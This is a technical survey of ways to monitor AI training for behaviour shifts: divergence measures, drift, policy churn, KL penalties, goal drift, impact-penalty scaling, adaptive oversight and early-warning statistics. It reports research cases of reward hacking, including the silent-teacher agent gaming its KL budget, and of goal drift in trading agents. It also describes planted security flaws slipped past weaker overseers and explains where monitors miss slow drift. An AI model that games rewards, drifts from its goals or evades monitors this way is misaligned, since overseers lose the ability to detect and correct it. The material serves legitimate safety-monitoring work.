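$$H^2(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Some researchers report the squared Hellinger distance and others report its square root, so a threshold from one paper may not fit the values in another. For example, when a policy that chooses left or right moves from even odds to going left 90% of the time, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.106 and its square root is 0.325. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for the same change is 0.102.

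The last step, combining the distances, matters at least as much as the choice of formula. Suppose the policy makes that same move in just one of 10,000 states, or in all of them. The Jensen–Shannon readings are:

| Where the policy changed | Mean | Maximum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state in 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Every state | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0 |

The mean reflects how widespread a change is, but a rare change barely affects it. The maximum captures the largest change, but it can be just as high when the policy has changed in one state as when it has changed in all of them, and a big sample nearly always includes one such state. The range, the maximum minus the minimum, is high when a policy mostly matches the old one but occasionally departs from it. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the mean Hellinger distance worked better on three tasks and the range on two.

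A mean divergence can hide rare but important changes in a language model, where each action is the choice of a token (a word or part of one). Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it stays well defined when memory limits allow them to store only the most likely tokens. Under one training recipe, more than 98% of token positions had a divergence near zero. They then let the original model write answers and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two diverged strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on a competition exam from about 8% to about 25%, which matched the trained model.

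### Change per update and drift from a reference

The two policies can be consecutive versions, which gives the change per update, or one can be a fixed checkpoint, which gives the drift from that checkpoint. These two measures can behave very differently.

Suppose the probability that a robot turns left at a junction rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in 100 equal steps of 0.005. The KL divergence of each version from the one before is between 0.00005 and 0.00007. An alarm set at 0.0001 stays silent throughout, and a rule that looks for spikes finds none, because the readings are almost flat. Yet the drift from the first version to the last is

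$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75} = 0.549 \text{ nats}$$

and the robot now usually does what it used to do one time in four.

Adding up the 100 readings understates the drift. Their sum is about 0.0055, a hundredth of the KL divergence from start to finish, because the KL divergence of a small change shrinks roughly with the square of the change. Halving each step would double the number of readings but roughly quarter each one. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, avoids this problem. Each step measures 0.005, and the 100 steps add up to 0.5, which is also the distance from start to finish.

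Slow drift is a realistic worry because popular training algorithms limit the size of each update, and many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change. Trust region policy optimisation, from 2015, keeps the KL divergence between successive policies small, and its successor, proximal policy optimisation, clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The change measured at each update therefore partly reflects a limit that the engineers set.

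Drift can indicate how much of its earlier behaviour a model has lost. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model trains on a new task. They trained dozens of models with different methods and settings, and measured each one's KL divergence from the original model using only inputs from the new task. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image problem and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting less consistently. A monitor could use the divergence to estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. But the study related the drift of trained models to skills they had already lost, so it doesn't show that drift rises before forgetting begins.

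A reference that moves forward with training resets the drift each time, and slow change can then escape it too.

### Policy churn

A per-update reading can also be high when nothing of interest is happening. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating Q-values and always taking the action with the highest estimate. For such a "greedy" policy, the total variation distance in a state is 1 if the preferred action has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so the average over states is the fraction of states in which the preferred action has changed.

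A single update switched the preferred action in about 9% of states for one standard agent and 6% for another. At roughly 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in each state. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000, compared with a measured value of about one.

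Most of this change had little to do with new strategies. After agents' scores had levelled off, each update still switched the action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where the agent was arguably already playing perfectly. This happens partly because many different policies are equally good. Steering makes no difference while a character is falling, and going up and then left often leads to the same place as going left and then up. After the agent had mastered a small game called Catch, the switching that continued was concentrated in states where the choice didn't matter.

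Interchangeable actions don't fully explain the churn. Giving agents extra redundant controls hardly changed the amount of switching, and most switches in Atari were not between equivalent actions. The researchers concluded that churn comes mainly from noisy updates to a deep network in which every update can affect every state. Replacing the deep network with a linear function partway through training greatly reduced the churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that churn in the Q-values and churn in the policy reinforce each other and bias later updates.

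Churn may help agents learn, because it makes them try different things. Atari agents often did well without deliberate random actions, but removing both the random actions and most of the churn from their play made performance collapse in most games.

A change in a tenth of all states can therefore be an ordinary reading for an alarm, and a new strategy that alters the agent's choice in 1% of states will barely change the reading. Adding up the readings doesn't show how far the policy has moved either, because most of the steps cancel out. The sum can reach a million, while the total variation distance between any two policies can't exceed 1.

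These figures apply to greedy policies, where a tiny change in two nearly equal Q-values counts as a complete switch. Schaul and colleagues thought policies that output probabilities directly might change more smoothly, although one preliminary result suggested high churn in some of those agents too. Anyone setting a threshold first needs to measure the ordinary churn of their own training method.

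### Small changes with large consequences

The more dangerous case is a small change in action probabilities that has a large effect. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to choose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a flawed reward that prioritised the cost of insulin. The trained policy's action probabilities were close to those of a sensible reference policy, but it tended to give slightly less insulin. These small shortfalls accumulated, and the patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range.

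Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare where the policies end up. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state *s* taking action *a*:

$$\text{occupancy}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\Bigl(\Pr[s_0 = s, a_0 = a] + \gamma \Pr[s_1 = s, a_1 = a] + \dots\Bigr)$$

Each Pr is a probability when the agent follows the policy, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A distance between two occupancy measures reflects the change in glucose levels even when each dose looks normal. In the diabetes simulator, penalizing this distance during training worked much better than penalizing changes in action probabilities. The best penalty on action probabilities left the patients about as well off as the reference policy did, with a true score of about −73,000, while the best occupancy penalty raised the score to about −48,000.

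Occupancy is harder to measure, because it usually requires training a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. It also loses much of the early warning that makes policy distances attractive, because it can't reflect dangerous glucose levels until some patient, real or simulated, has reached them.

A policy that gets better at its task also visits new states, so a large occupancy distance does not mean that something has gone wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four gridworlds with three policies each: a safe starting policy, one that exploits a flawed reward, and one that does the task as intended. It checks whether any penalty weight would rank the intended policy first. When the penalty was the KL divergence between occupancy measures, no weight did so in any of ten runs in two of the four worlds,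 because a weight large enough to rule out the exploiting policy also ruled out the intended one.

### KL divergence from a trusted base

The same gap between actions and consequences matters for the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to a trusted base model. The forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* opens with the question of how much safety this penalty provides. The poster had the impression that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score well and that language models rarely do. One possible reason is that modern training shifts probability towards good actions while changing the policy as little as possible.

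The post illustrates this with a machine told to get someone's mother out of a burning building. A pure optimiser might get her out by blowing the building up. A policy that starts from ordinary behaviour and is rewarded in training for carrying people through the front door is unlikely to try explosives unless something similar has worked before. The author concedes that people want a limit on changes in outcomes, and that a limit on changes in actions is only a proxy for it.

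A more sceptical commenter in the same discussion argues that the penalty works sentence by sentence, so it stops a model from producing gibberish but does little to constrain long-term plans. A model can still write fluent paragraphs that conclude it should cheat.

An experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, supports the reply. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's answers sounded positive. A base language model played the student and served as the reference. The agent had a fixed budget of KL divergence for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and keeping turns short and empty let more of them fit in the conversation. An automated judge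 preferred the base model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, the base model also predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. A measurement taken late in such a conversation would be close to zero even while the agent, acting as a teacher, ignored a student who needed help. The same problem can arise whenever a monitor compares a policy with what the trusted policy would do in a situation the first policy has created. The average per token is also misleading, because it fell when the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, although silences were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues recommend monitoring the total.

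They also point out that two policies can each be close to a third in KL divergence but far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and a base model that imitates this person presses it one time in a thousand. If an agent copies the base model exactly, its divergence from the base is zero, and the person's divergence from the base is only 0.001, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. A low divergence from an imitation of trusted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the agent behaves as the trusted person would.

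*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes another weakness, which appears when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still common enough to matter. If an agent raises the probability of an action from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats. If the reward for that action is too high by a million, the average reward still rises by about 1,000, so the penalty hardly discourages the change. A forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests capping the factor by which the odds of any action may rise. A monitor could log the largest such factor alongside the KL divergence, and would record a thousandfold increase in this example.

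The optimistic argument is strongest for single actions that the base model would almost never take, and even then it holds only if the penalty is large compared with the reward. It is much weaker for plans made of ordinary-looking steps, and a KL measurement would also be least useful as a warning for those plans.

### Goal drift in language model agents

A language model agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because its input grows as it adds to the record of its own work. The same input still produces the same probabilities, so the distance between checkpoints is zero. Researchers therefore measure this kind of change by comparing the agent's behaviour at different times.

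In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The agent's instructions set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Each stock was either profitable or low in emissions, so pursuing one aim meant sacrificing the other. Each test run had a baseline run in which the agent started with no holdings and nobody pressed it to change course.

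The main score compares φ, the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(\varphi_{\text{baseline}} - \varphi_{\text{test}},\ 0)$$

If the share is 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. A second score, for inaction, measures how much more of the final portfolio is still in stocks that the agent should have sold, compared with the baseline. Arike and colleagues set negative differences, which indicate movement towards the goal, to zero and then averaged each score over 20 pairs of runs. An agent whose choices merely vary from run to run can therefore get a positive average, which matters if the threshold is low.

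In one set of tests, news stories and messages from stakeholders pushed the agent towards a competing goal. With simple instructions, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agent's goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent to completely ignore the competing goal reduced drift in every model.

In another set of tests, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to its real goal of low emissions. Agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift in 240 runs, but its inaction score reached 0.72 after the longest phase (64 quarters) when the pressure also continued. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell the old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

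The researchers then tested possible causes. Filling the history with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. Clearing the history but keeping the portfolio removed the upward trend. When the researchers replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern in their history. Most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also links drift to accumulated history, as well as to outside pressure and conflict between the instructions and the model's values.

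A goal-drift score describes the behaviour itself, so it can define a behaviour shift, but predicting one would require a different measurement. The action score is also slow to detect a shift, because it covers all purchases since the test began. With equal budgets each quarter, an agent that invested perfectly for 20 quarters and then bought only the wrong stocks would have put only about 5% of its total budget into them after one more quarter.

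*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from the agent's current holdings, so the score can return to zero if the agent recovers. Newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But when given a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. After the longer temporary phases, most models spent their new money correctly but kept the old stocks. A score based on purchases alone would have counted them as fully recovered.

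## Putting the readings on a usable scale

Goal-drift scores compare shares of a budget, so they lie between 0 and 1. Most of the other readings have no fixed range, and a number that is alarming in one run can be ordinary in another.

### Why raw readings can't be compared

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, so its readings are in the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. If a designer multiplies those rewards by 10, the best policy for each stays the same, but every Q-value and every reading becomes ten times as large. Two teams may therefore get readings of 50 and 5 from their robots for the same broken vase.

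The penalty is also a sum over auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default in their gridworlds. If the rewards are similar, the penalty for the same action is about six times as large with 30 rewards as with five.

Readings summed over an episode grow with its length. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for this, but the average then hides a short burst, just as it hides a change in a single state. The same problem occurs with text. The total KL divergence between two language models grows with the number of tokens, while the average per token can be misleading, as it was for Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher. Recording the total, the average and the largest single value is safest.

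### Scaling attainable utility

Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for one step:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The reading is then a fraction of what the agent could have achieved anyway. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 10 no longer changes it, because the factor cancels. But the method requires positive rewards, and the reading depends on where their zero is set. Adding a constant to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, yet with the paper's discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 to a reward adds 250 to each of its Q-values. The penalty is a difference between Q-values, so it stays the same while the scale it is divided by grows. A change of 2 against a baseline of 20 gives a reading of 0.1 before the addition and 2/270, or about 0.007, after it.

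Their other suggestion was to divide by the penalty for some mild action, such as moving one square. Added constants then cancel as well, and a reading of 5 means five times the impact of a step sideways. But the designer has to find an action that is mild in every state. At the top of a staircase, a step sideways has a large impact, and dividing by it would make whatever the robot does there look harmless. If the mild action has no impact, the ratio is undefined. Neither scale helps when the auxiliary rewards have different units, because the reward with the largest numbers dominates both sums.

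In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) dropped the state-dependent scale and simply averaged over the auxiliary rewards. They tested this in SafeLife, a set of games in which an agent builds or removes patterns of cells and should leave the green ones alone. They usually needed only one auxiliary reward, the output of a network trained to compress the agent's view of the game into a single number. Averaging stops the number of rewards from affecting the size of the reading, but the reading is still in the rewards' units. Because those units came from a trained network, readings from agents with separately trained networks may not be comparable.

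A variant proposed for much more capable agents divides the difference by the gap between the value of the agent's best action and the value of doing nothing. In the earlier off-switch example, these values were 250 and 249. Dividing the difference by 249 gives a reading of 0.004, which nobody would notice, while dividing it by the gap gives 1. This overcorrects for an alarm, because with a single auxiliary goal, the best action for that goal always gets a reading of 1, whether it disables an off-switch or moves the robot one square closer to a door.

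### When the scale causes the spike

Dividing a reading by any baseline can itself produce a spike if the baseline is small. A change of 2 in attainable utility becomes 0.1 when divided by a baseline of 20, and 4 when divided by a baseline of 0.5. An alarm set at 1 would sound only in the second case, although the action changed the agent's abilities by the same amount in both.

The baseline is small when the agent can achieve little by waiting, for instance when a robot's battery is nearly flat. If rewards are positive, a loss can't give a reading above 1, because the agent can't lose more than everything it had. A reading of 4 must therefore come from a gain, such as the robot finding a charger. A large baseline causes the opposite error, making readings too small, which is harder to notice. If an agent has built up its attainable utility to 200, a change of 2 gives a reading of only 0.01,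 so the measure becomes less sensitive as the agent becomes more powerful.

In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so the reading is exactly 1, whatever else the agent did. An alarm set just below 1 would sound every time the agent completed its task.

A floor under the denominator limits the problem. With a floor of 5, the two readings in the first example become 0.1 and 0.4. Logging the change and the baseline separately also lets an engineer see which one moved.

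### The penalty weight

Lindner and colleagues note that the weight on an impact penalty, λ, generally has to convert units of impact into units of reward. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 100, they must also multiply λ by 100 to keep the same best policy. Lindner and colleagues also note that a suitable λ makes the penalised agent behave as it would under a fixed cap on impact.

Early researchers chose the weight on the impact penalty by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues tried only eight values, each about three times the last. Turner and colleagues set the weight, λ, to 0.67 by default in the gridworlds. When λ was above 1, their agent never finished, because reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and incurred a penalty of λ.

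In SafeLife, the researchers tuned their settings on one task, where the side effects of an agent trained with AUP were 28% of those of an agent trained without a penalty. With the same penalty weight on three other tasks, the figures were about 75%, 63% and 39%. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the original task made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

The useful range of λ can be very narrow, according to Lindner and colleagues, who credit the point to Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose a careful plan earns 0.8 with an impact of 1, a reckless plan earns 1 with an impact of 1.3, and doing nothing scores zero on both. The agent chooses the careful plan only if λ is between 0.67 and 0.8. A designer who starts at 2 and lowers λ in steps of 0.5 will see the agent do nothing at 1 and choose the reckless plan at 0.5.

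*Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, a forum post on the gridworld results, reports that the experiments support starting with very little permitted impact and raising the limit in steps. That approach is much safer when harmful plans have far more impact than useful ones. If the reckless plan's impact were 10 instead of 1.3, any λ between 0.02 and 0.8 would produce the careful plan.

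The tuned weight λ sets how much extra reward the agent needs to accept one more unit of impact. With a λ of 0.67, it will accept that unit for any extra reward above 0.67. This weight is sometimes mistaken for an alarm threshold, but it doesn't show which readings are unusual. Changing the units of the task reward changes the right λ but not the impact readings. Designers also choose λ by looking at how the trained agent behaves, whereas a threshold depends on how often readings reach a given level in healthy runs and before a shift.

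Mixing the two can also distort the log. In SafeLife, the weight rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. Anyone who logged the weighted penalty instead of the measure itself would have seen a hundredfold rise even if the agent's impact had stayed constant.

### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that sets the weight automatically while the agent works. They keep the form of AUP but replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a weaker language model or a simple rule. The main agent proposes several actions, and one of the options is always a cautious baseline, *a*₀. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

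$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\bigr|$$

The system picks the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, where *U* is the main agent's own rating. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. So 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one, which is a harm rate of one in twenty. There is no scale term because the weight adjusts to whatever units the scores have.

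#### What the guarantee covers

Let λ̄ be a weight so high that the system always chooses the baseline. Since the baseline is harmless by assumption, λ can't rise more than one step above λ̄. The total loss in excess of the target is equal to the change in λ divided by η, so it has a limit too. After *n* actions,

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

If λ̄ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/*n*. With a 5% target, the average loss after 300 actions is therefore at most 8.7%, and this limit approaches 5% as *n* grows. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

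It also assumes that somebody observes the loss after every action. A bounded delay and random errors that average out to zero each add a term that shrinks with time, but a consistent bias in the judgements can permanently shift the long-run rate. The overseers must also score every alternative at least slightly differently from the baseline, because no weight will stop a harmful action that gets exactly the baseline's scores.

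The guarantee also covers only the average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight falls after every harmless action, so the system is most permissive after a long run of them.

#### The experiments

The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The patch with the least effort was the baseline.

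| Target rate of harmful patches | Actual rate | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline patch every time | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates are close to the targets, but at the 5% target the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than the baseline, out of a possible 17. The researchers also knew which patches contained a flaw because they had requested the flawed ones. A company using the method would have to find out quickly, for nearly every patch, whether it contained a flaw.

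A replication with GPT-5.4 models varied the number of overseers. The penalty is a sum, so it grows with each overseer added, but λ settled at a lower value to compensate. For a 5% target, the actual rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. In another test, the chance of a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% for the middle hundred issues. The method accepted 6.1% harmful patches in that stretch, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold accepted 18.2%.

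Overman and Bayati also tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records unethical acts. For targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the violation rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% in one game and 6.1%, 8.2% and 12.0% in the other. Without oversight, the rates were 21.5% and 30% respectively. Sonnet 4.5 played the games and also judged the violations that set both the baseline and the weight. The results therefore show that the method can control the number of violations Sonnet counts, and the accuracy of that count depends on Sonnet's judgement.

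Overman and Bayati compared the method with a fixed weight in a gridworld where the agent crossed a field with many animals in summer and few in winter. The overall rate of harmful steps was almost the same for both, about 22.5%, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with the fixed weight. In a winter example, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. The other agent explored nearly twice as many cells but did almost three times as much harm (55 against 19), which Overman and Bayati consider the right trade-off. A fixed alarm threshold has the same weakness as a fixed weight when ordinary conditions change.

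The moving weight climbs when harm becomes more common, but only after someone has recorded the harm, so it can help detect a shift in behaviour but can't give early warning of one. The penalty Δ is more promising because the overseers produce it before the action takes place. Overman and Bayati use it to choose actions and don't test whether it rises before a shift.

### Standard scores

For monitoring, there is a simpler way to remove units. A standard score is the distance of a reading *x* from the mean *m* of some reference readings, in standard deviations *s*:

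$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

If the KL divergence from a reference policy has averaged 0.05 nats with a standard deviation of 0.01, a reading of 0.08 has a standard score, *z*, of 3. Multiplying every reading by 10 or adding a constant to all of them leaves *z* unchanged.

*KL divergence explosion*, a documentation page for a tool that monitors training runs, describes an alarm of this kind. The tool computes the mean and standard deviation of the divergence over the last 100 training steps, after a warm-up of 20 steps. It issues a warning when the divergence is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean and a critical alert at 4.5. The page recommends raising the warning threshold to 5 for runs in which the divergence is naturally bursty. It also says that reward hacking usually follows such an explosion, but gives no data for this.

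A score of 3 may be more common than it sounds. If readings follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 is at least that high, which means 13 or 14 false alarms in 10,000 steps. For other distributions, up to one in ten can be. Impact readings are often far from normal, with long quiet stretches and occasional large values, so the false alarm rate has to be measured on real runs.

Standard scores also bring back the problem of small denominators. If a quiet stretch shrinks the standard deviation to 0.001, a rise from 0.050 to 0.055 nats scores 5. A large spike has the opposite effect, lowering later scores for as long as it stays in the window of reference readings. If 100 readings have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a new reading of 2 scores 10. Replacing one of the 100 with a 5 raises the standard deviation to 0.41, and the same reading of 2 then scores only 2.3. Using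 the median and the typical distance from it avoids most of this, since one extreme value barely changes either.

### Rolling and frozen references

The reference readings can come from a rolling window, which moves forward with training, or from a frozen one, which stays at an early period. The choice of window is separate from the choice of reference policy, so a team can measure drift from a fixed policy and still compare each reading with the previous 100.

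A rolling window hides slow drift. If the divergence rises by the same small amount at every step, the current reading exceeds the mean of the previous 100 by 50.5 times that amount, and their standard deviation is 28.9 times that amount. The score is therefore 50.5/28.9, or about 1.7, however steep the rise. A policy moving at a constant rate could get arbitrarily far from its starting point without reaching a score of 3. Random noise in the readings lowers the average score further.

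The monitoring tool can instead freeze the mean and standard deviation when the window first fills. This catches the steady climb but also raises alarms during normal learning. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference policy begins with zero divergence and has to move away from it to learn anything. If the first 100 readings average 0.02 nats with a standard deviation of 0.005, a healthy run that later reaches 0.2 nats will score 36. The documentation therefore warns that the frozen setting is more sensitive late in long runs.

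A team can run a rolling window to detect sudden jumps and a frozen one alongside it to detect drift, provided the frozen window's limit allows for ordinary learning. A team that has trained similar agents before can instead compare each reading with readings from the same stage of earlier healthy runs. This accounts for normal learning and can still reveal drift specific to the new run, but it works only if the new run has a similar task, model and training method.

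### Choosing a scale

A team can settle the scale before it sets any threshold:

1. Log the unweighted measure, and keep the penalty weight in a separate column.
2. Where readings add up over steps, tokens, auxiliary rewards or overseers, record the total, the average and the largest single value.
3. If the measure involves a division, log both parts and put a floor under the denominator, based on its usual range in healthy runs.
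4. Convert the readings to standard scores, with a floor under the standard deviation too. Use a rolling window to look for jumps and a frozen or stage-matched reference to look for drift.
5. Multiply all the auxiliary rewards by 10, add a constant to them, and recompute the readings from a recorded run, with any floors converted to the new units. If different steps now raise the alarm, it is responding to the choice of units.

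## When a sudden change gives advance signs, and how an alarm reads them

A standard score measures how unusual one reading is. Ecologists and climate scientists, who have spent decades trying to predict sudden collapses, mostly look instead at how much a series of readings fluctuates and how long it takes to settle after a disturbance. Both shift before some kinds of sudden change, and neither does before others.

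### Critical slowing down

Take a quantity that random disturbances keep pushing away from its usual level. A simple model of its distance *x* from that level is

$$x_{t+1} = \phi\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

Here φ is the fraction of the distance that remains after one step. If the noise has variance σ² and the variance of *x* has settled at *V*, one more step produces a variance of φ²*V* + σ². This has to equal *V*, so

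$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

| φ | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | Steps until half a disturbance has faded | Share left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.6 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 25.3 | 34 | 82% |

The disturbances are equally large in every row, but the variance grows because more of each old disturbance remains when new ones arrive. For the same reason, each reading becomes more like the one before it. The correlation between each reading and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, equals φ in this model.

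Near some tipping points φ approaches 1. Imagine a ball in a bowl that slowly flattens on one side. After each push the ball rolls back more slowly, and when the side is gone it rolls away. The standard example is the fold bifurcation, in which a stable resting point merges with an unstable one and both vanish. Its simplest equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu - x^2$$

While μ is positive, *x* rests at √μ, and small displacements shrink at a rate of 2√μ. When μ falls from 1 to 0.01, that rate drops from 2 to 0.2. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down. Once μ is negative, there is no resting point, so *x* diverges, even though μ has changed smoothly. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that the theory requires conditions to change much more slowly than the system recovers.

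### Building the alarm

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) demonstrated the usual procedure on a simulated stock of plants. The grazing rate rose slowly over 1,000 steps, and the plants collapsed at about step 970, shortly after the rate passed a fold.

They first removed the trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the series. A trend can look like slowing down. For example, 100 readings on a straight rising line have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.97 without any disturbances. But smoothing that follows the readings too closely also removes the slow fluctuations the method depends on.

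They then moved a window along the series one step at a time, and computed the variance and the lag-one autocorrelation of the readings inside it:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+1}-\bar{x})}{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

Their window held 485 readings, half the series. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest a window of at least 30 to 50 readings. The team with the box-carrying robot tests a checkpoint every ten training steps, so it would need 500 training steps to fill a window of 50.

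Dakos and colleagues used Kendall's τ to decide whether the autocorrelation was rising. Across all pairs of values, τ is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. They got 0.944, so the later value was higher in 97% of pairs. However, overlapping windows share most of their readings, so a high τ can easily arise by chance. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 artificial series with the same short-term correlations but no approaching collapse, and checked how often τ came out as high. These series can also be used to set an alarm threshold, for example at the value of τ that only 5% of them exceed.

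Dakos and colleagues knew when the collapse happened and cut the series just before it. A live alarm has to repeat the test as new readings arrive, which gives it many more chances to go off by accident.

The readings also have to be close together. Suppose φ rises from 0.9 to 0.98 per training step, but the team takes a reading only every 100 steps. The autocorrelation between successive readings rises from almost zero to just 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a window of 50 readings. The variance still rises almost fivefold, since it doesn't depend on how far apart the readings are.

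Warning signs are harder to read in neural network training than in lakes or pastures, because engineers change the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each update. For a single parameter in a bowl-shaped loss with curvature *h*, ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η gives φ = 1 − η*h*. With η at 0.1, φ rises from 0.5 to 0.98 if the bowl flattens and *h* falls from 5 to 0.2. It rises by the same amount if the bowl keeps its shape and an engineer lowers η from 0.1 to 0.004, as many training schedules do towards the end. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by the variance, which is multiplied by 19 when the bowl flattens but divided by 33 when the learning rate falls, because smaller steps also add less noise. An alarm on a training run should therefore require both φ and the variance to rise, and engineers should log every change to the schedule next to the readings.

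### Sudden changes without advance signs

A single hard knock can also push the ball out of a bowl that has not flattened. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the example of a megafire that destroys a forest. They expect no advance signs in such cases, because the forest was as stable as ever until the fire.

An unlucky run of ordinary disturbances can have the same effect. The typical waiting time for such an escape grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the noise variance. If that ratio is 10 and the noise variance doubles, escapes become about 150 times as frequent, but the variance of the readings only doubles and their autocorrelation does not change. If the noise is strong but constant, the readings may show no trend at all. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, simulated such escapes and found no consistent warning before them.

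A system can also tip because outside conditions change too fast for it to follow. The ball travels with the bowl if someone moves it slowly but falls out if someone jerks it sideways, although the bowl keeps the same shape. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) used a simple climate model to show that a fast enough change in conditions can tip a system without noise or loss of stability.

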